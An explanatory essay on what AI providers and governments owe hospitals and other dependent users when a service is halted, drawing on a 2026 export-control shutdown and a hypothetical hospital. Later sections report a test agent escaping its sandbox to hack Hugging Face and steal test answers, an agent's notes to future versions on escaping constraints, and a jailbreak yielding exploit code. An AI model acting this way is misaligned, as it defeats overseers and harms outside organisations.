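# Obligations to third parties when halting AI services that others depend on

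## Who relies on an AI service and what it means to halt one

An AI service is a trained computer model that runs in a data centre and answers requests over the internet. Hospitals, businesses and public offices send it text, images or recordings and rely on the answers in their daily work, but they hold no copy of the model. The company that runs the service can switch it off, and in some circumstances the data centre's owner or a government can too. Stopping a dangerous model may protect many people, but it also takes a working tool away from users who did nothing wrong, some of whom look after patients. Whoever halts a service for safety therefore has to decide how much those users' reliance should count against the halt, what warning and substitute to give them, and who should bear the loss.

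Generative AI (the kind that writes text) has spread quickly in American hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 77% used it in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was drafting clinical notes from recordings of visits, and 54% used AI of some kind to support clinical decisions. Among the hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from an outside firm other than the maker of their patient-record system. These figures measure use, which is weaker than dependence, so a hospital trying a note-writing tool on one ward counts the same as one that could no longer staff its emergency department without AI.

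### From the developer to the patient

An AI service usually involves four kinds of organisation or person. The developer trains the model and usually runs it as a service. A cloud platform rents out the computers and often also sells access to several developers' models. A deployer, such as a software vendor or a hospital, builds the model into its own product or work. A downstream user is anyone who relies on the service, directly or through a deployer.

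Carta Healthcare, a software vendor, is an example of the full chain. According to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Carta uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock platform to extract information from patient records for hospitals' clinical registries. The chain is shorter at Banner Health, a group with 33 acute-care hospitals, because the group is itself the deployer and there is no vendor in between. Banner built its own tool on Claude through Bedrock and opened it to more than 55,000 employees, according to Anthropic's *Banner Health battles physician burnout with Claude-powered AI platform*.

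A few companies supply a great many others, directly or through intermediaries. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracts relationships among about 9,700 organisations and people from more than 13,000 public documents. It defines one organisation as upstream of another if the first provides inputs that materially enable the second's AI work. The best-connected tenth of companies accounted for about 80% of the recorded ties between companies. Counting only supply relationships, 924 organisations were within two steps downstream of Anthropic and 852 within two steps of OpenAI. The search began from 36 model makers and counted reported ties without measuring money or need, so the figures are a better measure of reach than of dependence. Still, halting a service near the top of this network could affect many organisations. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the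 example of a healthcare app built on another organisation's language model, where a flawed update or a unilateral decision by the model's provider can disrupt every product that depends on it.

The companies at the top of the supply chain often cannot see what they would be stopping. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that each party generally sees and controls only the component it manages. A developer may see a stream of requests from a cloud platform without knowing that some come from an emergency department. Hospitals, in turn, often lack a full picture of the AI components inside the products they buy, as the *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US health organisations, warns. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of the problem to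 commercial confidentiality, which keeps knowledge of risks inside each firm, and part to risks that appear only when several firms' components interact. That analysis concerns faulty outputs, but it also applies to halts. The vendor knows which wards will lose their tool but cannot keep the model running. Only the developer can do that, and it does not know which wards would be affected.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a business customer use Claude to power products for its own customers and end users, but the agreement binds only Anthropic and that business. Anthropic accepts no liability for what a suspension costs the customer, and the terms cap most other claims at the previous twelve months' fees. A patient can seek a remedy from the hospital that treats her, and the hospital can seek one from its vendor, but neither has an agreement with the developer.

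A third party is a person or organization that is affected by a halt but has no contract with whoever halts the service, so who counts as one depends on who starts the halt. If a vendor withdraws a product that a hospital uses, the hospital can invoke its contract with the vendor. If the developer stops the model underlying the product, the hospital is a third party, as its patients are. A government that orders the halt may have no contract with anyone in the chain. The people furthest from the developer have the most at stake. The developer loses some revenue and the hospital loses staff time, but a seriously ill patient may be harmed by an hour's delay in care.

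### Five ways a service can stop

A precautionary halt means stopping or restricting a service because it may cause serious harm, before the harm is certain. Four other events can also leave a nurse without the service, but they raise different duties.

Users can ask a provider for competent engineering to guard against accidental outages, and for quick repair and honest status reports when one happens. Afterwards, they can ask for whatever the contract promises for lost hours, which is often only a service credit, meaning a discount or extra allowance.

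In a planned retirement, the developer withdraws an old model on a date it chooses. Its main duties are to give users long notice and help them move off the model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to negotiate at least 12 to 18 months' notice before an AI product reaches its end of life. It adds that the company that makes a vendor's underlying model, which it calls a "fourth party", may retire the model without giving the vendor a say. For comparison, Anthropic promises in its standard terms to give 30 days' notice before ending a customer's contract without cause.

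An account ban targets one customer whom the provider suspects of breaking its rules or the law. That customer can reasonably expect reasons and a chance to respond. The provider's duty to the customer's own users is harder. Anthropic reserves the right to suspend a customer's entire access when any of that customer's users breaks Anthropic's usage policy, so one user of a hospital tool could in principle cause all the others to lose access.

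Insolvency also differs because the company can no longer keep its promises. Compensation is worth little when claimants must compete with other creditors. Users need to get their data back and have the service kept running long enough for them to move. The Council lists vendor failure among the unplanned endings and recommends settling rights to extract data in the original contract.

A precautionary halt combines features that these other events have only separately. Someone chooses it, usually in a hurry, on evidence that may turn out to be wrong, and largely for the benefit of people outside the contract. It therefore raises a duty to have good grounds, which would make no sense for an accidental outage, and a duty to give notice, which may conflict with the purpose of stopping. It also leaves open who should pay for the losses when nobody has done anything wrong.

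Standard contracts hardly address this case. Anthropic's listed grounds for suspension are a risk to its services, a breach of the rules, a legal prohibition, a material rise in cost, and a supplier cutting Anthropic off. The list does not explicitly include a danger the model poses to outsiders, although the terms offer the service "as available" and do not warrant uninterrupted use.

### Who can halt a model, and which models

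Halt authority is the power to stop a deployed AI service. The developer has it most directly, since it can refuse requests from everyone, from one region or from one account, or remove a single capability. A cloud company also has it because the model runs on its machines, and at least one developer, Anthropic, has planned for that in its clause about suppliers. A vendor can withdraw its own product and a hospital can stop using it, but neither can stop the model for anyone else.

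Governments can order a halt, though the legal basis varies. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Two days earlier, the healthcare vendor Commure (2026) had announced one of them, Fable 5, for its platform. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a legal briefing from the British industry group NEPIC, notes that the European Union's AI Act lets authorities order the withdrawal of some high-risk systems in certain circumstances, and that Britain's export-control law could apply to AI technology leaving the country. It also cautions that hosting a model in Britain does not protect a British customer, because the technology company can connect to the data centre from abroad and shut the service down.

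American legislators want a more explicit power. On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026; Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large provider to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". These incidents include unintended conduct by the model that kills ten or more people. They also include interference with an instruction to shut the model down, so an order could come before anyone is harmed. The provider would have to notify operators and users "to the extent practicable". By October, members of Congress had introduced two more bills on controlling or stopping AI systems, according to *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026).

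All of this works best on hosted models. A developer who hosts a model can limit how fast people use it, revoke access, update its safeguards or discontinue it. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model, for anyone to download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the developer loses all of these controls over downloaded copies.

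*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI rolled back the update by returning everyone to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published and which users were downloading more than three million times a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a model after its weights are published.

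A cloud company can still stop serving a published model from its own machines, but its customers can run the same weights on another host. A copy downloaded to a hospital's own computers would keep working through a halt, and that also means no one could withdraw it if it proved dangerous.

### A hospital group at 5 pm on a Friday

In this invented example, a hospital group has six hospitals with 1,200 beds, and about 800 people a day come to its six emergency departments. It buys a tool from a software vendor that also supplies 40 other hospital groups, some of them nearby. The tool sends its requests through a cloud platform to one developer's model. The hospital group has a contract with the vendor, the vendor with the cloud platform, and the cloud platform with the developer.

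The model does three jobs. In the emergency department, it uses the nurse's first observations and the patient's record to suggest how urgent the case is, and the nurse confirms or changes the suggestion. It drafts the doctors' notes from recordings. It also sorts messages that patients send through the group's website and flags the urgent ones. These uses are realistic. Anthropic markets Claude for sorting patient messages and as a base for note-writing products, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council places AI-driven triage in its second-highest risk class, "high impact".

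Between 5 pm and midnight on a Friday, 42 emergency patients arrive each hour, seven at each hospital. Without the tool, a nurse takes eight minutes to triage a patient instead of four, and a doctor takes ten minutes to write an emergency note instead of three.

| Task | Work arriving | Staff on duty | Staff time with the model | Staff time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | 42 patients an hour | 6 nurses, one per hospital | 168 minutes an hour | 336 minutes an hour |
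| Emergency notes | 42 patients an hour | 24 doctors, four per hospital | 126 minutes an hour | 420 minutes an hour |
| Patient messages | 3,000 over the weekend | 2 nurses, 32 hours in all | 5 hours | 50 hours |

Six triage nurses have 360 minutes between them in each hour. They are busy 47% of the time with the model and 93% without it, which leaves almost no slack when several patients arrive together. The group had two triage nurses in each department every evening before it bought the tool, and has since cut that to one. The extra note-writing takes 294 minutes an hour, equal to the working time of almost five of the 24 doctors. About 60 of the 3,000 messages need an answer the same day, and two nurses reading every message would not finish by Monday. The group still has a paper triage form, but staff last practised with it fourteen months ago.

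At 5 pm an outside researcher sends the developer evidence of a way around the model's safeguards that would let anyone use the model to break into computer networks. The developer finds the evidence credible and expects to need 48 hours to confirm or dismiss it. The problem does not affect the quality of the triage suggestions. If it did, the hospital would probably want the halt too, and most of the conflict would disappear. The developer cannot tell which requests come from hospitals.

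### Three views and the questions that divide them

Some argue that a developer should stop a model as soon as it judges the danger serious enough, without waiting for users, and that hospitals that rely on it should have prepared for this. Others argue that users' reliance should limit halts. On this view, a company that invited hospitals to build on its service, or a government that lets them do so, needs a stronger reason to cut them off than to cut off a casual user, and in some cases should keep the service running for them. A third position is that halts should move in steps from throttling the service to full shutdown, with arrangements for critical users settled well in advance.

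The disagreement depends heavily on facts, starting with how much harm a sudden loss does. If six nurses with paper forms can manage a weekend, an immediate halt does little harm. The case for limits is much stronger if patients deteriorate in the queue, or if neighbouring hospitals lose the same tool at once and cannot take the overflow.

It also matters whether partial service is safe. In engineering, graceful degradation means designing a system so that losing a part reduces the service instead of ending it. The developer might block questions about computer security and leave triage running, or roll users back to an earlier version. A block helps only if users can't get around it, and a rollback only if the earlier version lacks the same weakness. Even a full stop needs a safe state, in which the system leaves no task dangerously unfinished. A triage tool isn't in a safe state if it has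 assessed a patient but not yet placed them in the queue.

The risk of leaving a service running also limits how much notice its users can get. Two hours' notice would let the hospital call in more triage nurses and set up its fallback (whatever takes over when the service stops, whether an older model, another supplier's model or people). But it would also leave the model open to attackers during that time, and a public warning may help them find the weakness.

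Finally, someone has to pay for the extra nurses and for any injury. A service credit would go to the vendor and might never reach the hospital. If the hospital sued for negligence, many courts would also apply the economic loss rule, which generally bars compensation for purely financial loss. Making the developer pay would spare the hospital these costs, but it would also give the developer a reason to hesitate to halt the service at 5 pm.

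## AI services that have been halted and what their users were given

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off its two newest models for every customer. This shutdown is the clearest real example of a precautionary halt to an AI model on general sale. Services that ended for other reasons provide a comparison for judging how well the June users fared.

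### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. The letter took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the two models for everyone. It kept its older models running, including Claude Opus 4.8.

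CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not itself require a general shutdown. The government and Anthropic were therefore both responsible for the decision. An American hospital with only American staff would have lost Fable 5 because Anthropic could not tell it apart from the users the government meant to exclude. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, argues in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* that the administration's "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included".

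The government did not publish its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of sensitive American goods and technology. Under their "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

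How well these rules fit depends on what the government was treating as the export. A model's weights are technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a request, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of the model's answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled information. A ban on all foreign use goes further than controlling weights or particular answers. Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners using American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend it to remote access. Rozenshtein reasons that to justify the blanket ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

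### The disputed evidence

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model to get round its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described the result as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

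Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It said on the evening of the shutdown that the letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all the models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

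Anthropic had an interest in that result, but people outside the company gave similar accounts. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and said the prompts were designed for defensive work. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order.

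The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) objects that Anthropic had advertised the exceptional danger of its Mythos-class models and then dismissed a jailbreak of one as trivial. These two positions are compatible if the jailbreak reached only abilities that weaker models also have, as Anthropic's tests indicate. On the evidence now public, the halt looks broader than the danger required. But the government has not published its account, and on 12 June nobody had yet completed the comparison with weaker models.

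Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Customers therefore couldn't easily tell whether they had lost the model because of a safety decision or a political dispute, and because the letter gave no reasons, they couldn't estimate how long the halt would last.

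### What happened to customers' work

Customers got no warning. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces the notice from Anthropic's status page, timed at 12:50 am on 13 June. If that time is in Universal Time, the notice appeared at 8:50 pm Eastern on 12 June, about three and a half hours after the letter arrived. Amazon's cloud division posted its own notice 36 minutes later, copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), telling customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Anthropic has not published exactly when access ended. If it had told customers when the letter arrived at 5:21 pm, some might have gained a few hours to prepare, though it was under an order to cut access at once.

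Software that requested Fable 5 by name stopped receiving responses. The web-hosting company Netlify runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to various AI models, and Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) preserves Netlify's notice that requests to Fable 5 were failing. Netlify marked the incident resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before the model came back, so a customer who checked only the incident's status could have wrongly believed that Fable 5 was working again.

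When Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, lost access to Fable 5, it automatically moved affected customers' AI agents to Opus 4.8. Its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* explains that the agents would stay there after Fable 5 returned unless the customer switched them back. Neither of Anthropic's statements covers conversations that were open or requests that were still being processed when access ended. That may not matter much for a website, but a hospital's triage tool might have been left in an unsafe state.

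Businesses could fall back on Opus 4.8, but switching took more than changing the model name in their code. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised affected businesses to search for every product that might call the suspended models indirectly, including tools set to adopt the newest model automatically. It also told them to check whether their validation procedures, promises to customers or industry rules required a review before they used a substitute, and to record what they had switched to and when. A hospital vendor, for example, would need to know that the older model sorts urgent cases about as well as the newer one, which would be hard to find out on a Friday night unless it had already tested both.

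The fallback, Claude Opus 4.8, had raised error rates for 42 minutes on 17 June, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports errors across several Claude models six days later. Anthropic did not link either incident to the shutdown. Even so, a user whose only substitute comes from the same developer can lose both the original service and the substitute at once.

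Little harm to named users has been documented. The healthcare vendor Commure, which had just adopted Fable 5, does not appear to have reported any injury or interruption to care. SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, a post on a vendor's blog, says that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access eleven days after receiving it. Mythos 5 was three days old by then, so the agency's access must have begun with an earlier preview version. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that some American partners kept that preview throughout. Few organisations could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and those that had been using an older Claude model the week before could return to it.

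### The return and the extra allowance

Access returned in stages, starting with organisations that the government trusted. On 26 June, the government cleared Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a cybersecurity newsletter. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds waited a little longer. They would have included any hospitals using Fable 5 through Amazon's Bedrock, the service through which Banner Health reaches Claude.

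Fable 5 returned with more restrictions. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Fable 5 now notifies the user when a request is blocked and passes it to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that the model also refused basic biology questions.

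Subscribers then received an extra allowance, though it was not compensation. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that paid plans were originally to include Fable 5 until 22 June, after which subscribers would pay separately for each use. The shutdown removed the last ten days of that period. When the model returned, Anthropic let Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise subscribers spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on it through 7 July. TweakTown criticized this as less than the launch offer in *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic extends Claude Fable 5 access to July 19 amid user backlash* reports that Anthropic then extended the allowance to 12 July and later to 19 July. Nineteen days at half the limit equal about nine and a half full days, so a heavy user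 ended up with roughly what the launch offer would have provided.

Anthropic confirms the allowance but has not described it as redress, and its *Claude Fable models on your plan* calls it a "promotion". From 20 July, the company also gave Pro subscribers a one-time credit of $100, and Team customers the same amount for each standard seat. *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* presents the credit as help with the move to paid use and does not mention the June shutdown. Neither offer covered businesses that pay for each request their software sends, as the vendor of a hospital tool normally would.

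It is less clear whether customers could get refunds. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology-advice site, mentioned a refund deadline of 20 June but warned readers to check with Anthropic, because a refund would conflict with the company's standard policy. Anthropic does let customers in Britain and the European Economic Area ask for a partial refund within 14 days of purchase. No customer appears to have sued over the shutdown. Consumers did sue Anthropic that month, but the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, says their complaint was about usage limits on the $200-a-month Max plan.

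### Four endings for other reasons

GPT-4o is the best-known case of users getting a model back by complaining. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, though businesses that used the model through OpenAI's programming interface kept it. Many ChatGPT users objected, some because they had grown attached to the older model's manner. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could have it back. He later promised plenty of notice before any final retirement. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

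The US government gave itself much longer when it dropped Anthropic as a supplier. On 27 February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products immediately but allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, which had Claude on its classified networks. Anthropic offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition took. Litigation then complicated the plan. By November, a California court had found one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic unconstitutional and an appeals court had upheld another, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

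Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and kept its service running while it looked for a buyer. Its *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists continued operation as part of the plan. The winning bid, made in early December, was a little over $32 million and still needs court approval. Users' data will move to the new owner, except the accounts and data of people under 18. Before the auction, 42 state attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats. A bankrupt service can evidently keep running for weeks if it is worth more to creditors that way than shut down, but users may have little say over who gets their conversations.

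In the fourth case, Anthropic cut off one business customer, Windsurf, whose coding tool relied heavily on Claude. In June 2025 Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice before removing nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 models. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf looked for capacity from other hosts, offered Google's Gemini at a discount and let its users connect their own Anthropic accounts. Direct access returned in July, after a different company, Cognition, bought Windsurf.

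| Case | Who decided | Notice | Fallback | Remedy | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government ordered a ban on foreigners; Anthropic disabled both models for all | None | Older Claude models | Promotional allowance for subscribers | 19 days for Fable 5; 14 days for Mythos 5 at about 100 US organisations |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | None | GPT-5 | Model restored to paying subscribers | Days for paying subscribers; permanent for free users |
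| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI | 15 days | Newer OpenAI models | None announced | Permanent |
| Anthropic as a federal supplier, 2026 | US government, as the customer | Up to six months for the Pentagon; none for most agencies | Other suppliers, with Anthropic's help during the move | Does not apply: the user chose to leave | Meant to be permanent; still in litigation |
| Character.AI, from October 2026 | The company, its creditors and a bankruptcy court | About eight weeks from bankruptcy to auction | The same service under a new owner | Limits on transferring minors' data | No general shutdown by early December |
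| Windsurf, June 2025 | Anthropic | Less than five days | Other hosts and models; users' own Anthropic accounts | Windsurf's own discount on Gemini | About six weeks |

### What made the difference to users

The US government gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's models and, less than four months later, gave Anthropic's other customers no time. The dangers differed, since a jailbreak that works for anyone might do harm within hours, whereas the Pentagon's complaint was about what its supplier would permit. Still, the government was willing to keep using models from a company it called a security risk because an abrupt stop would have disrupted its own work. Unlike a hospital two or three contracts away from the developer, the government knew where it depended on Claude and could set the timetable.

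Access to older models probably helped the June users more than any notice they could realistically have been given. Opus 4.8 was available from the first minute, so Cosmic's customers could carry on without doing anything. This was partly luck, because the order covered only two named models. Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 4.8 could also do what had alarmed the government in Fable 5, so an order aimed at that ability might have removed the fallback too.

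No provider that ended a service is known to have paid users for indirect losses, such as overtime or missed work. Restoring the service was usually the most valuable remedy, and users' bargaining power affected how soon that happened. ChatGPT's subscribers could cancel and complained loudly in public. Patients waiting in an emergency department are unlikely to exert the same pressure because they don't know which model is sorting the queue.

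These cases are too few and too different to establish a typical notice period or rate of harm. They are also little guide to what would happen if a hospital lost a model after using it for years and cutting staff in reliance on it, because the only precautionary halt among them stopped a three-day-old product. The lack of reported injuries in June is weak reassurance, because the product was so new and because Anthropic might never have learned that a patient had been harmed.

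## The view that safety halts should not wait for users

Supporters of fast halts draw their main example from a test at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well an AI agent (a model that takes actions on computers) could exploit software flaws. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, without some of the usual safety filters, in a test environment that should have had no internet access. It escaped through a software vulnerability and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

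The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states described the incident in a letter to OpenAI on 3 August, drawing on press reports and Hugging Face's investigation. They counted more than 17,000 hostile actions. OpenAI did not realise that its agent was responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI. Earlier warnings included notes that one agent had left, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI's products "may pose an imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm". They asked the company to stop such tests until it could show that it controlled them.

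Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had got into outside companies' systems. A contractor had given those models internet access they should not have had, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" (Newsweek, *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI*, 2026). The incidents also affected state policy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024, but in September 2026 he told state agencies to draft rules that revived the idea (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Two months later he proposed letting state officials order an emergency shutdown.

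All of these incidents happened during tests, so stopping the agents would not have taken a tool away from any hospital. They are good evidence that a developer can lose track of a model for days, but weaker evidence about what a developer should do when thousands of organisations are using a model it has to stop.

### The case for stopping first

Supporters of shutdown laws mostly argue for the power to stop a model and say little about the people who would lose access to it. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, in announcing the AI Kill Switch Act, quotes Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, who wants the government to be able to shut AI systems down if they endanger national security. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation wants people to keep "a foot ready at the brake". Neither discusses users. Lieu wants officials to restrict a model before shutting it down. The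 case for not waiting for users therefore has to be drawn from these supporters' arguments about danger.

The harm that a halt could prevent may be far larger than the harm from the interruption, and it may be impossible to undo. *California takes another crack at regulating AI* reports that a panel of experts convened by Newsom warned in 2025 that without safeguards, powerful AI could cause "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms". If halting a model for a weekend would cost its users $100 million in total, and an attack using the model would do $10 billion of damage, the halt is worth its cost on average if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than one percentage point. If the evidence of danger turns out to be wrong, the developer can restore the service on Monday, but it can't so easily retrieve stolen data or repair a wrecked network after an attack.

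This argument needs a threshold of evidence. Several Anthropic researchers have warned that rogue AI could destroy humanity, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Without a threshold, even a tiny probability of that outcome would justify stopping almost any advanced model on any day. The calculation should also count only the damage that the halt would prevent. Anthropic's tests after the June shutdown found that other companies' models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so a determined attacker might have switched models. Rep. Ted Lieu has acknowledged that his bill does not cover models whose weights anyone can download, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

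Delay makes things worse because agents and attackers work quickly. If OpenAI's agent spread its 17,000 actions evenly over the four days it was reportedly loose, it took about three actions a minute, and two hours' notice to users would have allowed about 350 more. A system may also become harder to stop once it has spread across many computers, because shutting down one would not stop the others.

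OpenAI has since adopted a version of the halt-first rule for its own agents. Axios reports that when the company's monitoring system raises an alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company thinks this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The rule is easy to accept for an internal experiment, where a false alarm delays some researchers by an afternoon. A false alarm would do much more harm if it halted a model that sorts emergency patients.

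Counting users' reliance against a halt could also reward developers for becoming indispensable. If officials may stop a model only when the danger outweighs users' losses, each additional hospital that depends on the model makes a halt harder to justify. A developer could gain protection by selling cheaply to emergency departments or making it hard to switch suppliers. In the hospital example, the group's cut in triage nurses would help keep the model running under such a rule, even though the cut made the model no safer.

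Reliance on a service already leads to delays in practice, as the Pentagon's six months to stop using Claude showed. But patients did nothing to create the dependence, and it seems unfair to ignore their safety to discipline a developer. A rule could consider the danger to patients and disregard the developer's lost revenue. But the developer would still benefit from any delay granted for the patients' sake, so the incentive would remain unless the delay also carried some penalty for the developer.

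Lieu's comparison with product recalls supports a further argument, that nobody has a right to keep receiving a dangerous product, even to meet their own customers' expectations. Lieu (2026) points out in *AI is already too powerful* that American regulators order contaminated food off the shelves, pull hazardous toys from the market and make carmakers recall vehicles with serious defects.

The comparison works best when the product endangers the person using it, who is then better off without it. The hospital's triage tool works correctly, and the danger is to strangers whose networks someone might attack with the same model. Car recalls are a closer comparison, because a car with bad brakes also endangers other people. But most owners keep driving a recalled car until a garage can repair it, and regulators tell them to stop at once only for the worst defects. So even if users have no right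 to a dangerous product, that doesn't settle how quickly the supplier must withdraw it.

### The regulator that waited

The Boeing 737 MAX is a real case on which to test these arguments. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, according to Gizmodo. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed it down. Eight days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. Boeing began to redesign the software.

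On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's 30-year life, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Even for this estimate, they assumed that 99 of every 100 pilots would respond correctly. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react, although the FAA's guidance was based on a reaction within four. Boeing had apparently never told the FAA about that test.

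The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. Its head of safety, Ali Bahrami, later confirmed to committee staff that the agency had decided the changes could wait. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the five months after the first crash, bringing the fleet to 387.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people (Roll Call, *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2019). By 12 March, authorities in China, Britain, Germany and several other countries had grounded the model, but the FAA's acting head said its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next day, Boeing showed the agency that the flight had followed a similar path to the 737 Max that crashed earlier, and described a part from the wreckage that was consistent with an MCAS failure. The FAA then grounded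 the fleet.

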